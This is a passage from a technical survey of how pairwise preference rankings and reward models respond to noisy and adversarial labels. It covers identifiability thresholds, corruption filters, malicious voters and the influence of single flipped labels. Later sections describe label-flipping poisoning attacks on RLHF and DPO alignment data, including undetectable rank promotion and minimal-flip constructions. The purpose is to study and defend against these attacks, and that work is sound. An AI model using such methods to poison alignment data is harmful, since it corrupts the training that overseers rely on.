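The reassuring results assume that errors do not depend on the content of the answers, except perhaps by being more common on close pairs, and that every kind of pair has an error rate below one half. Independence between labels matters less. Braverman and Mossel note that their proofs can be adapted to dependent errors, as long as each label remains more likely to be right than wrong whatever the other labels are. Shah and Wainwright need no limit on the error rate, but only because they define the correct order by the choices annotators make, so if annotators consistently misjudge an item, counting wins will reproduce the misjudgment.

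Suppose that 5% of the comparisons in a dataset pair a confident false answer with a hesitant correct one. Given time to check the facts, 80% of annotators would choose the better answer in any comparison. In practice they work quickly, which flips 5% of the labels on ordinary comparisons and 70% on those with a confident falsehood. The overall flip rate is 8.25%, which looks mild compared with the rates in the experiments above.

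On ordinary pairs, 77% of the labels still favor the better answer. On the confident-falsehood pairs only 38% do, so a reward model that can distinguish these pairs from ordinary ones will score the false answer higher. Ten times as many labels would only make the wrong verdict more certain. With the overall rate of 8.25% as its estimate of e, the noise correction moves the 77% to 82%, close to the true 80%, but moves the 38% to 36%, further from the true value.

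A very simple reward model might avoid the reversal. If correctness were its only feature, it would have to pool all the labels, and because 75% of them favor the better answer, it would prefer correct answers everywhere. A large network can also represent confidence and hesitation, and can learn that hesitant answers lose even when they are correct. An audit of 200 randomly chosen pairs would include only about ten that compare a confident answer with a hesitant one, too few to stand out in an overall error rate. Auditing 200 such pairs would make the reversal obvious.

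## Adversarial changes to a network of comparisons

Random flips partly cancel out when a developer combines many comparisons. An adversary can avoid this by choosing flips that all support the same false ranking. The damage then depends on which pairs of items annotators compared. Researchers represent these pairs as a comparison graph, a network with one node per item and a link for each compared pair. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) reports that Chatbot Arena's graph had 129 models and 3,455 compared pairs in September 2024, about 42% of the 8,256 possible pairs.

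### When the true scores remain recoverable

*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) studies how many of these links an adversary can falsify before recovering the true scores becomes impossible. In its model, annotators compare each linked pair L times with Bradley-Terry probabilities, and the dataset records the share that each item won. The adversary knows the true scores and all the honest data, and may change a pair's recorded share, delete the pair, or invent results for a pair that nobody compared. The unit of corruption is therefore a whole pair, and falsifying one may take many flips.

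Agarwal and colleagues remove sampling noise by letting L grow without limit, so that the data give the exact probability for every uncorrupted pair. They prove that the true scores are then identifiable, meaning that the data determine them uniquely, if and only if uncorrupted pairs outnumber corrupted ones across every cut. A cut is a division of the items into two groups, and the pairs across it are those with one item in each group.

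The example has five items, labelled A to E here. An item's strength is the exponential of its Bradley-Terry score, so an item of strength 7 beats one of strength 14 a third of the time. Annotators compared seven pairs, AB, AC, AD, BD, CD, CE and DE. The adversary wants to promote A and B, and changes only the three pairs that link them to the other items. A's recorded win rate rises from 33% to 64% against C and by the same amount against D, and B's rises from 50% to 78% against D.

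| Item | True strength | True place | Strength after the attack | Place after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | last | 14 | second |
| B | 14 | tied second | 28 | first |
| C | 14 | tied second | 8 | tied last |
| D | 14 | tied second | 8 | tied last |
| E | 21 | first | 12 | third |

The false strengths fit all seven recorded shares perfectly, so an auditor who has only the data would find nothing wrong. The attack doubles the strengths of A and B and multiplies the others by 4/7, which keeps the odds within each group the same, so the four untouched pairs still fit. It adds log 3.5, or about 1.25, to the score gap between A or B and any other item. If each pair had 30 comparisons, the attack would take about 26 flips out of 210.

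The adversary needs to change only two of the three pairs. The false strengths then fit six of the seven pairs, while the true ones fit only five. Changing a single pair is enough to make E's score ambiguous, because annotators compared E only with C and D. If the adversary changes E's result against D, the two results imply different scores for E, and nothing in the data shows which is right.

An honest majority across every division is sufficient because no false set of scores can also fit a majority of the pairs across every division. Given a false set of scores, put two items in the same group if the true and false scores agree on the gap between them. A pair that links two different groups can then fit the true scores or the false ones, but not both. Across the division between any one group and the remaining items, the honest pairs are the majority and all fit the true scores, so the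 false scores can fit only a minority.

### Thin links between groups

The condition is easiest to break where few pairs link two large groups. Suppose there are two groups of 50 items, and annotators compared each item with all 49 others in its own group and with just one item in the other group, which makes 2,500 pairs. Only 50 of these pairs link the groups, so an adversary can remove the honest majority among them by falsifying 25, or 1% of all pairs. No item has more than one corrupted pair among its 50. The order within each group is unaffected, but nobody can tell how the groups compare.

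Agarwal and colleagues found even weaker links in two real datasets used in earlier ranking studies, one of GIFs and one of YouTube videos. Both had divisions where a single corrupted pair broke the condition. Weak links can also distort rankings without an adversary. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that retiring models from Chatbot Arena can leave its graph sparse or disconnected. In the paper's simulations, a Bradley-Terry fit on a dense graph closely matched the models' true skills, while a fit on a sparse or disconnected graph misranked several models.

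The training data for a reward model is a more extreme case. When each answer appears in only one comparison, the graph consists of isolated pairs and the majority condition gives no protection, so any protection has to come from features that the answers share.

### The one-quarter threshold

Thin links are very unlikely in a random graph, where every pair has the same chance of being compared. When such a graph isn't too sparse, Agarwal and colleagues replace the condition on every division with a limit on each item. If the adversary can corrupt at most a fraction γ of any item's pairs, the true scores are almost certainly identifiable when γ is below 1/4, but the adversary can almost certainly make them unidentifiable when γ is above 1/4.

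If 100 items are each compared with about 40 random opponents and the adversary divides the items into two groups of 50, each item has about 20 opponents in the other group. Falsifying 10 of those 20 pairs, a quarter of the item's 40, removes the honest majority. Smaller groups are harder to promote because more of their members' opponents lie outside the group. If a group contains a fraction x of the items, about 1 − x of each member's opponents are outside it, so the adversary must corrupt a fraction (1 − x)/2 of each member's pairs. This is 45% for a group of 10 items and nearly 50% for a single item. The threshold is a quarter because the even split requires corrupting the smallest fraction of each item's pairs.

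The even split takes 500 corrupted pairs out of 2,000, whereas promoting one item takes only 20, which is half of that item's pairs and 1% of the total. A company that wants to raise its own product would concentrate on that product's pairs, so knowing that less than a quarter of the data is corrupted offers little reassurance unless the limit holds for every item. *Robust-Sorting and Applications to Ulam-Median* (2025) studies the case where some items have no such limit. Every comparison involving one of these "bad" items may be arbitrary, as when a judge has favorites, and the aim is to order the other items correctly.

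Random graphs are also assumed more for convenience than because people collect comparisons that way. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* (2026) notes that most sharp guarantees for individual scores depend on this assumption. Even genuine extra data can violate it, so *Top-K ranking with a monotone adversary* (2024) studies an adversary who can only add comparisons to a random graph and cannot falsify any result.

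### Finding corrupted pairs

Even when scores are identifiable, they may be hard to find. There are about 3 × 10^38 ways to divide 129 models into two groups, too many to check one by one. Agarwal and colleagues instead look for contradictions around cycles, which are closed loops of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that one item beats another equal the ratio of their strengths, so the odds around any cycle must multiply to 1.

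In the five-item example, the true odds are 1/2 for A over C, 1 for C over D, and 2 for D over A, and their product is 1. If the adversary changes only the pair AC, so that A's odds become 7/4, the product is 3.5. At least one pair in the loop must then be false, although the product doesn't show which. If the adversary also changes AD, the odds of D over A fall to 4/7 and the product returns to 1. This is why the full attack on all three linking pairs is undetectable.

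The filter works in four steps:

1. List the short cycles whose odds do not multiply to roughly 1. For 100 items with about 40 opponents each, short means at most five pairs.
2. Give every pair a suspicion between 0 and 1. The suspicions around each inconsistent cycle must add up to at least 1, and the total for each item's pairs must stay below a set limit. Among all the assignments that satisfy this, a linear program finds the one with the smallest total suspicion.
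3. Delete every pair whose suspicion exceeds a cutoff, which is 0.16 in this example.
4. Fit scores to the remaining pairs with a random-walk method similar to Rank Centrality.

A badly corrupted pair can't remain after the third step if a short path of honest pairs also remains between its two items. The pair and the path would form an inconsistent cycle of at most five pairs, each with a suspicion below 0.16, so the cycle's total suspicion would be less than the required 1. Most of the proof shows that the deletions leave enough honest paths.

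For n items with an average of d opponents each, Agarwal and colleagues prove that the filter works if the corrupted fraction of each item's pairs is at most

log d / (125 log n).

This is never more than 1/125, or 0.8%, far below the 25% at which the scores stop being identifiable. An item needs at least 125 opponents before the guarantee covers even one corrupted pair. In simulations the filter did much better than the guarantee. With 50 items, about eight opponents each, and between 5% and 25% of each item's pairs corrupted, its error stayed flat until the corruption rate became large, while the errors of maximum likelihood and an ordinary spectral method rose steadily from the start.

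A simpler method closes the gap between 0.8% and 25%, at least when the honest shares are exact. *Message Passing Least Squares Framework and its Application to Rotation Synchronization* (2020) describes earlier work that recovers positions on a line from corrupted differences by minimizing the sum of absolute errors. Bradley-Terry scores are positions on a line too. Each recorded share implies a score gap y, the logarithm of the odds, and the method chooses the scores s that minimize

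Σ |s_i − s_j − y_ij|,

after capping any shares of 0% or 100%.

Raising the true scores of one group by an amount c adds c to the sum for each honest pair that links the group to the remaining items, while each corrupted pair that links them can reduce the sum by at most c. The sum therefore rises whenever most of these pairs are honest. Any other change to the scores is a combination of such shifts for nested groups, and their effects on honest pairs add up in the same way. So whenever Agarwal and colleagues' condition holds, the true scores give the smallest sum, and an ordinary linear program can find them. Agarwal and colleagues had left open whether an efficient method exists for every graph that meets their condition, and this linear program is such a method when the shares are exact.

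All of these methods are limited because real shares are not exact. Agarwal and colleagues drew about 1,600 comparisons for every linked pair in the noisy version of their simulations. With a single comparison per pair, each recorded share is 0% or 100% and the implied gaps are infinite, so the cycle test cannot be used.

Honest votes may also fail the test. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. They attribute this to how people compare near-copies, which differ in only a few details. A filter could flag these genuine preferences as tampering. The same objection applies to *Evaluating Visual Properties via Robust HodgeRank* (2014), which looks for a small set of outliers in the cyclic part of the data.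 *CURATRON* (2024) filters preference data for language models by separating a table of win probabilities with a simple, low-rank structure from a few corrupted entries, so it could also treat honest departures from that structure as corruption.

### Malicious voters

An adversary may control voters instead of pairs. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) assumes that some voters are malicious, know the items' true strengths and everyone else's votes, and can coordinate. Voters are assigned to pairs at random before anyone votes, so each pair receives a mixture of honest and malicious votes.

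Rank Centrality, the random-walk method, fails in this setting. Datar and colleagues prove that, for some sets of strengths, any constant fraction of malicious voters leaves an error that does not shrink as the dataset grows. The voters can cause this error by voting for the weaker item every time. *A Tale of HodgeRank and Spectral Method* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker with complete information can make the method produce a ranking of the attacker's choice.

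Like one-sided errors, such votes can mislead a method that pools all votes, even if only a minority of voters cast them. If honest voters choose the stronger item with probability p, it is expected to get less than half the votes once more than 1 − 1/(2p) of all voters always choose the weaker one. That threshold is 32% when p is 0.73. The reversed voters in Suh and colleagues' model do less harm because they sometimes choose the stronger item. Datar and colleagues simulated 200 items with strengths drawn evenly between 1 and 100, so the stronger item in a pair wins about 69% of honest votes on average. By the formula, the votes on a pair with that average split evenly when about 28% of voters are malicious. In the simulation, Rank Centrality's ranking was close to random when around 30% were malicious.

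To do better when the majority vote on a pair is wrong, Datar and colleagues use each voter's answers to many questions. For each item, they ask the same group of voters to compare it with all its opponents. For every way of splitting those opponents into two sets, their filter measures how strongly each voter favors the item against one set relative to the other. Honest voters are the majority, so they cluster around the median. If more voters lie far from the median than chance would explain, the filter removes them. A malicious voter who wants to avoid removal must vote much like an honest one, and so can do little damage.

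With 40 opponents there are about a trillion ways to split them, so a faster version handles the opponents in small batches. Datar and colleagues prove that the error goes to zero as the number of items and votes grows, as long as the malicious share of voters stays below one half by some fixed amount. But with the constants from the proof, the filter would not remove anyone unless there were more than 10^21 items, so Datar and colleagues set looser thresholds by hand for the experiments. With those thresholds, the filter roughly halved Rank Centrality's error against the attack that worked best against the filter, in which all malicious voters follow one random order.

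No method works once half the voters are malicious. Honest voters might follow one set of strengths while an equal number of malicious voters follow another. If the two groups exchanged strengths, the votes would look exactly the same but the right answer would be different, so any method must fail in at least one of the two cases.

The thresholds of 1/4 and 1/2 both come from requiring an honest majority across every division of the items. They differ because Agarwal and colleagues' adversary chooses which pairs to corrupt, while Datar and colleagues' malicious voters judge pairs that someone else assigns. Only half of an item's pairs cross an even division, so an adversary who chooses the pairs can remove the honest majority by corrupting a quarter of them, all crossing pairs. Malicious voters who are assigned pairs can't concentrate on the crossing ones. They cast about the same share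 of the votes everywhere, so they reach half the votes across a division only when they are half of all voters. This protection would disappear if voters could choose which pairs to judge.

Neither result can replace the other. Suppose that 1% of voters are malicious and each pair receives 100 votes. About 63% of pairs will contain at least one malicious vote, so most of the graph counts as corrupted under Agarwal and colleagues' definition, even though a typical pair's vote share has moved by only about a percentage point. The guarantee for Agarwal and colleagues' filter stops at a corruption rate of 1/125. Datar and colleagues write that the filter can tolerate a rate of 1/4 on dense graphs, but the earlier paper proves that figure only for identifiability.

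### How far a ranking moves

Corruption that hides the exact scores may barely change a ranking, and a ranking may also change while the true scores remain identifiable. Goibert and colleagues measure the effect on the ranking itself with a breakdown function. For each distance δ, it gives the smallest fraction of the data that someone must change to move the ranking by at least δ:

ε*(δ) = the smallest ε at which changing a fraction ε of the data can move the ranking by δ or more.

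Distance here is the share of item pairs that change order, from 0 for an identical ranking to 1 for a complete reversal. Unlike an ordinary breakdown point, which is a single number, this function separates small disturbances from large ones.

Goibert and colleagues apply it to voters who each submit a complete ranking. They summarize the votes with the Kemeny median, the ranking that disagrees with the voters on the fewest pairs in total. In an example with four items, changing less than 5% of the data reverses more than half of the item pairs.

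This is possible because a complete ranking counts as a vote on every pair of items. Suppose that 52 voters rank four items ABCD and 48 rank them DCBA. The median ranking is ABCD, but if three of the 52 switch to DCBA, all six pairs reverse. If all 100 had ranked the items ABCD, 51 would have to switch to reverse them. Separate comparisons give an adversary less leverage, since each flip changes the votes on only one pair.

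We can infer little from the example about voters who largely agree. *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* (2025) started from 21 rankings of seven items, all noisy copies of one original, and replaced some of them with copies of a very different ranking. With up to eight replaced, the median still matched the original ranking in most cases. A mean ranking, which minimizes squared distances, moved further from the original with every replacement.

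Two nearly tied items can be easy to swap even when voters agree on most of the order. Goibert and colleagues also tried a case where almost all voters held one of two rankings that differed only in the order of two neighbors. A tiny change in the data swapped those neighbors, but moving the ranking much further took a large change. They compare this to fake reviews, which can place one product above its close alternatives with little effort.

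Downward Merge builds rankings with ties. It starts from the median ranking and can tie a group of items if every pair in the group is within a chosen threshold of an even split. Suppose the order is ABCD, with B beating C in 52% of votes, C beating D in 51% and B beating D in 70%. With a threshold of ten percentage points, B can tie with C, or C with D, but all three can't tie because B against D is 20 points from an even split. Downward Merge starts with the most lopsided pair that the threshold allows, here B and C, because always starting with the closest pair would make some tied rankings impossible to produce.

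In tests with four items, this made the rankings considerably harder to change and barely reduced their agreement with the voters, both when Goibert and colleagues made the items nearly tied and when they drew the preferences at random. Part of the gain arises because one of the distances they use to score attacks does not count breaking a declared tie as a change. The threshold also needs some care, because at its maximum all items tie, which makes the ranking useless even though it is impossible to attack.

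Le Caillec and colleagues adapt the breakdown function to finite datasets by counting how many of the actual votes must change. They also prove a lower bound, which divides the distance from the average vote to the nearest change in the ranking by the most that one vote can contribute. This bound can be far below the number of changes needed. For example, suppose seven items are ranked by how many others each beats in a majority vote, and neighbors in the true order split the voters 62.5% to 37.5%. The bound guarantees that the ranking will survive changes to 1.4% of the votes. But reversing the closest majority requires changing 12.5% of the votes, so the ranking is about nine times as robust as the bound guarantees.

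In their simulations, they replaced random voters with voters who held the reverse of the true order, and recorded the lowest level of contamination at which any of 1,000 trials gave a wrong ranking. With 500 voters, that level was between 8% and 16%, depending on the number of items and the voting rule. With 100 voters, it was often 1%, the lowest level they tested. That low figure is probably due more to chance than to contamination, because with so few voters, a few percent of trials would put some neighboring items in the wrong order even if every voter were honest.

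### Identifiability and the flip count

The true scores are identifiable if some method could recover them from the corrupted data. The flip count is the number of flipped comparisons that changes the verdict of one particular fit, and it can be far smaller than the number of corruptions needed to make the scores unidentifiable. Suppose annotators compare every pair among 101 items ten times, or 50,500 comparisons in total. To make the true scores unidentifiable in Agarwal and colleagues' sense, an adversary must corrupt at least 50 pairs, which is half of the pairs that involve one item.

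Suppose the leading item has 703 wins and the runner-up has 700. All items face the same opponents equally often, so the Bradley-Terry fit ranks them by total wins. Flipping two of the leader's wins over the runner-up makes the totals 701 and 702, which puts the runner-up first. The adversary has changed the results for only one pair out of 5,050. However the items are divided, the comparisons between the groups are still overwhelmingly honest, but that doesn't protect a developer who runs the ordinary fit. With only ten comparisons per pair, two flips also look like chance, so a filter would have no basis for removing them.

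Voting theorists use a measure similar to the flip count, called the margin of victory. *Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (2019) considers tournaments in which each pair of items has one recorded winner. A winning item's margin is the fewest results someone must reverse to stop it from winning, and a losing item's margin depends on how many reversals would make it a winner. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* (2020) shows that one reversal changes an item's margin by at most 1, or by 2 if the item gains or loses its winning status. *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions* (2024) extends the measure to pairs that many voters have judged, so that it counts single comparisons, as the flip count does.

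One rule in that work, Borda's, orders items by their total wins. When annotators have compared every pair equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit gives the same order, so the two measures agree. A flip between the top two items reduces the difference in their wins by 2, while a flip between one of them and a third item reduces it by only 1.

In an uneven graph, win totals are no longer enough to determine the ranking. In the earlier example with five items, A to E, each of the seven compared pairs has 30 honest comparisons. E beat D by 18 to 12, so if those were the only comparisons, four flips would put D ahead. When the model is refit to all the comparisons, four flips are too few, because E's wins over C and D's results against the other items still favor E. A fifth flip puts D in first place. Installing the fully consistent false ranking took about 26 flips.

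## What one flipped label does to a fitted reward

With five items, trying a few flips and refitting is enough to find the flip count. A reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, too many for that approach. For a linear reward, meaning a weighted sum of features, a short formula approximates the effect of one flip on any verdict.

### The shift in the gradient

For comparison i, let x_i be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let w be the weights. The score gap is w·x_i, and the model gives the recorded outcome the probability q_i = σ(w·x_i). The comparison adds −log q_i to the loss. The gradient of this term, meaning its rate of change as each weight varies, is

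−(1 − q_i)·x_i.

Flipping the label changes the term to −log(1 − q_i), whose gradient is q_i·x_i. The difference between the two gradients is

q_i·x_i + (1 − q_i)·x_i = x_i.

A flip therefore shifts the gradient by exactly x_i, whatever the weights are. It changes the loss by log q_i − log(1 − q_i), which equals the score gap w·x_i. Because this change is linear in w, the flip leaves the curvature of the loss unchanged.

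*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves the same identity for DPO with log-linear policies, which make an answer's probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. The shift there is β·x_i, so a smaller β weakens each flip.

Before the flip, the fitted weights minimize the loss and its gradient is zero. Afterwards the gradient at those weights is x_i, and refitting moves the weights to a new minimum. How far they move depends on the curvature matrix

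H = Σ q_j(1 − q_j)·x_j x_j',

plus a term for any penalty on large weights. The prime turns a column of numbers into a row. To first order, the weights change by −H^(-1)x_i. If c is the feature difference between two test answers, their score gap changes by

−c'H^(-1)x_i.

The effect is large when the flipped comparison involves the same features as the test pair and few other comparisons provide evidence about them. Topic matters only through the features, so if "1+1=2" and "1+1=3" differ only in correctness, flipping a comparison that a correct answer won does as much damage on a history question as on an arithmetic one. The formula also takes little compute. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) uses the corresponding closed form for logistic regression on fixed features, and audits of vote datasets use similar influence calculations.

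### Flips and drops

Dropping a comparison removes its gradient, −(1 − q_i)·x_i, which shifts the total gradient by (1 − q_i)·x_i. To first order, dropping a comparison has 1 − q_i times the effect of flipping it.

If the recorded outcome had a fitted probability of 99%, dropping that comparison has only a hundredth of the effect of flipping it. The model would have predicted the outcome without the record, so dropping it changes little, but flipping it adds strong evidence against the current weights. If the recorded outcome was an upset with a fitted probability of 5%, dropping it has 95% of the effect of flipping it. An audit that only drops comparisons will therefore find influential upsets but can miss the damage someone could do by flipping predictable results.

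This ratio applies only to the first comparison changed. In the earlier example where A won 73 of 100 comparisons with B, flipping one of A's wins has 3.7 times the effect of dropping one. But removing A's whole lead takes only twice as many drops as flips. As the drops accumulate, A's remaining wins become less expected and the dataset shrinks, so each further drop has more effect.

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, compared flipping labels with dropping training points for ordinary classifiers. They fitted logistic regressions to several datasets, mostly text, and used influence formulas to estimate how many labels they had to flip to reverse one prediction. The figures below for dropped points come from a method by Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*.

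| Task | Training examples | Average flips | Average drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan defaults | 21,120 | 67 | 440 |
| Film reviews | 6,920 | 139 | 637 |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 49 | 412 |

Reversing a prediction takes between 4.6 and 8.4 times as many dropped labels as flipped ones, as one would expect if the models already predicted most of the influential labels fairly well. These counts are estimates, and when Yang, Xu and Yu flipped the labels they had identified and retrained, the prediction reversed in 51% to 87% of cases, depending on the dataset and features. The method also doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set of labels.

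They also trained models on data with random label errors. As the error rate rose from zero to 30%, the number of flips needed to reverse a prediction clearly fell, while accuracy on test data barely changed. A developer who watches only accuracy could miss a large loss of robustness. These models did not compare pairs of answers, but a linear reward is also a logistic regression.

### A verdict without a direct comparison

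Suppose annotators compared A with C 100 times and B with C 100 times, and nobody compared A with B. A beat C by 60 to 40, and B beat C by 55 to 45. With C's score set at 0, A's fitted score is log(60/40) = 0.41 and B's is log(55/45) = 0.20. The reward scores A 0.20 higher than B and predicts that 55% of annotators would prefer A.

Each item is its own feature here, so the only entries of H that matter are 100 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 for A and 100 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 24.75 for B. Flipping one of A's wins over C lowers A's score by about 1/24, or 0.042. Flipping one of B's losses to C raises B's score by about 0.040. The approximation predicts that flipping five of A's wins is just enough to reverse the verdict. In the exact refit, those five flips leave A and B tied at 55 wins each, and a sixth puts B ahead. Flipping six of the 200 comparisons, or 3%, therefore reverses the preference between two items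 that no annotator compared with each other.

If annotators had instead compared A with B directly 200 times and A had won 55% of the comparisons, A would have led 110 to 90, and reversing that lead would take 11 flips. Comparing them through C is less precise because the estimated gap between A and B includes the uncertainty in both of their gaps to C. About 49 direct comparisons would estimate the gap as precisely as all 200 comparisons with C.

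More comparisons have to be dropped here, and the number depends on which ones. B overtakes A after nine drops if they are all losses by B, but only after twelve if they are all wins by A. B's losses are less expected, because the model gives B a 55% chance of winning.

### Strong preferences

Suppose D beat C by 98 to 2 and E beat C by 96 to 4. D's score is log(98/2) = 3.89 and E's is log(96/4) = 3.18, so the gap is 0.71, more than three times the gap between A and B. Yet D has only two more wins than E. Two flips produce a tie and a third puts E ahead, so reversing this verdict takes half as many flips as reversing the verdict that A is better than B.

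C wins so rarely that each additional win changes the scores a lot. Flipping one D win raises C's wins over D from two to three, which lowers D's score by 0.42 and reduces D's predicted chance of beating E from 67% to 57%. In the earlier example, flipping one A win lowered A's predicted chance of beating B by only one percentage point. In the formula, D's entry in H is 100 × 0.98 × 0.02 = 1.96, compared with 24 for A.

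For changes this large, the first-order formula is no longer accurate. It predicts that each flip of a D win will lower D's score by 0.51, but the first two flips together lower it by only 0.71, because the curvature increases as the contest becomes less lopsided. After two flips, the formula would put E well ahead of D, but they are actually tied.

Flips and drops also differ greatly in their effect. If someone can only drop D's wins, it takes 51 drops for E to overtake D. But dropping three of E's four losses is enough, because those losses are nearly all the evidence that E is worse than D.

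Comparing D and E directly would make the verdict much harder to reverse. If D beat E in 67% of 200 direct comparisons, the score gap would again be about 0.71, but reversing it would take 35 flips. Six direct comparisons would be enough to estimate the gap as precisely as the 200 comparisons with C do. A penalty on large scores doesn't make the verdict harder to reverse. If the developer adds half the square of each score to the loss, the gap shrinks from 0.71 to 0.31, but three flips still reverse the verdict, because the item with more wins over C still has the higher score.

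Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, study the same effect in terms of probabilities. Because Bradley-Terry odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, they can derive how fast p_ij, the predicted probability that i beats j, changes with p_ik, the probability that i beats a third item k:

p_kj(1 − p_kj) / (p_ik + p_kj − 2p_ik·p_kj − 1)².

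This rate is about 1 for A, B and C and about 11 for D, E and C, so a one-point fall in D's win rate against C initially lowers D's predicted win rate against E by about 11 points. The rate can exceed 10 only if k's chance of beating j is below 9% or above 91%, and i's results against k are about as lopsided as j's.

In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, i beats k 99% of the time and k beats j 2% of the time. They consider two models that learn 99.99% and 98.01% for i against k instead of 99%. For the first model, they give a 96% chance that i beats j, although their formula yields 99.5%. The second model predicts that i beats j about half the time. Someone who saw only the predictions for i against k would think the two models nearly agreed. With 10,000 comparisons of i and k, 198 flips would lower i's win rate from 99.99% to 98.01%.

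Such extreme cases cover a small part of the possible range. By Xu and Kankanhalli's formula, the rate exceeds 2 in about 7% of all combinations of the two probabilities and exceeds 10 in only 0.3%. These percentages weight all combinations equally, but preferences close to 100% may be much more common in practice, for example when annotators compare safe answers with plainly harmful ones.

To see whether the effect appears in language models, Xu and Kankanhalli trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on invented preferences among a dog, a cat and a bird. They fixed the first animal's win rate over the second at 99%, varied the second's win rate over the third from 0 to 100%, and left out comparisons between the first and the third. They asked each trained model for its preference 200 times. Small changes in the training data sometimes moved a learned preference from near 0% to near 100%. These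 jumps only partly support the formula, because some occurred where it doesn't predict them. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the model's existing biases and difficulties in optimization explain those.

### Lower bounds and certificates

An attacker may want training to produce a particular set of weights. Because each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, Yang, Xu and Lai state exactly when this is possible. Let g be the gradient of the original loss at the target weights. Training on the altered data ends at the target only if the altered loss has zero gradient there, so the vectors of the flipped comparisons must add up to −g. This condition is also sufficient if the loss includes a penalty that makes its minimum unique.

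Finding the smallest such set is computationally hard in general, but a lower bound is easy to prove. If no answer's feature list is longer than 1 as a vector, the difference between two lists is no longer than 2, and one flip shifts the DPO gradient by at most 2β. The number of flips must therefore be at least

‖g‖ / (2β),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. If the attacker will accept a remaining gradient of length ε, the bound becomes (‖g‖ − ε)/(2β).

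This bound assumes that all the flips push in the same direction. Yang, Xu and Lai also prove two certificates that take the directions into account. Let V be the matrix whose columns are the flip vectors, and B the length of the longest one. No set of K flips can reach the target within ε if either of these conditions holds:

- ‖g‖ − ε > √K·‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the spectral norm, the most that V can stretch a vector of length 1.
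- (‖g‖ − ε)² > B²(K + μK(K − 1)), where μ is the coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two flip vectors.

The guaranteed minimum number of flips falls considerably as coherence rises. Suppose g is ten times as long as the longest flip vector and ε is zero. If all the flip vectors are at right angles to one another, μ is 0 and the second certificate guarantees that the attack needs at least 100 flips. Yang, Xu and Lai measured coherences of 0.263 and 0.807 in two sets of 401 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset. At those values the guarantee falls to 19 and 12 flips. When μ is 1, the guarantee is 10 flips, the same as assuming that every flip pushes in one direction.

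Because μ is the largest cosine in the dataset, two nearly identical comparisons are enough to bring it close to 1. The set with a coherence of 0.263 was selected to avoid similar comparisons. A large preference dataset will almost certainly contain some near-duplicates, so I expect the coherence certificate to add little to the simple bound there.

In the example with A, B and C, an attacker who wants A and B to exchange scores exactly needs ten flips, five of A's wins and five of B's losses. The gradient at the target has length 7.07 and each flip vector has length 1, so the simple bound gives at least eight flips, as does the coherence certificate. The spectral norm is 10, because 100 comparisons all push along the same line, so the spectral certificate, though also valid, can't rule out that one flip is enough.

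None of these certificates proves that an attack exists when its condition fails. In their experiments, Yang, Xu and Lai first chose which comparisons to flip, either seven out of 50 or ten out of 401, and then defined the target as the result of those flips. This guaranteed that a small solution existed, so the experiments tested how well two search methods could recover it, not how many flips a realistic attack needs. In a matched test with 50 comparisons, both methods found all seven flips, and retraining confirmed that the flips moved the policy.

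The small subsets also make the problem unusual, because each comparison had 768 features, more than the number of comparisons in either subset. The flip vectors were therefore probably linearly independent, and if so, only one set of flips can reach a given target exactly. When a dataset has many more comparisons than features, different sets can have nearly the same effect, and an attacker can choose the smallest one.

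### Different labels, same reward

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, work out how far this freedom can reduce the number of flips. They start with an existing set of flips and look for a smaller set that produces the same fitted reward.

For a fixed set of answer pairs, the labels affect a fitted linear reward only through one sum per feature. Each sum is taken over all pairs and adds the first answer's feature value minus the second's, weighted by the share of annotators who preferred the first. Two sets of labels with the same sums therefore give the same reward. This extends the earlier rule that fitted Bradley-Terry scores depend only on each item's total wins.

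Suppose a reward's only feature is length. Flipping ten comparisons in which the winner was 100 words longer shifts the gradient by 1,000 words in total. Flipping one comparison in which the winner was 1,000 words longer shifts it by the same amount and gives the same fitted weight on length, so one flip can replace the ten. If the reward also has a feature for politeness, the replacement must match the total shift on both features, so fewer sets of flips will work.

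With n features and N comparisons, the replacement labels must satisfy n equations, but there are N labels to set. The labels therefore need to change less when there are few features relative to comparisons. Kusaka and colleagues allow each label to be a fraction between 0 and 1, which turns the search into a convex optimization problem that standard software can solve.

Their bounds on the minimum cost separate the useful part of a plan from the waste. Let δ be the list of label changes in the original plan, and let Pδ be its projection onto the changes that affect the feature sums. The rest of δ cancels out and leaves the reward unchanged. If cost is the total amount of label change, the minimum is at least

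‖Pδ‖² / max|Pδ|,

which is the sum of the squared entries of Pδ divided by its largest absolute entry. The minimum is at most the cost of the original plan. It is also at most the sum of the absolute entries of Pδ, provided that adding Pδ to the original labels keeps every label between 0 and 1.

That condition often fails when each pair has a single label, because every label is already 0 or 1. In simulations with random features, Kusaka and colleagues found that the sum was still a good upper estimate whenever it was below the original cost. The sum was about three to four times the lower bound. The method began to reduce the cost when there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

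They then tested it on language models trained with DPO on two datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 comparisons) and Anthropic's HH-RLHF (160,800 comparisons). The original plan, which flipped 5% of the labels, came from RLHFPoison, an earlier attack that makes a model's answers longer. The last two columns of the table give the average increase in answer length compared with a model trained on the original labels.

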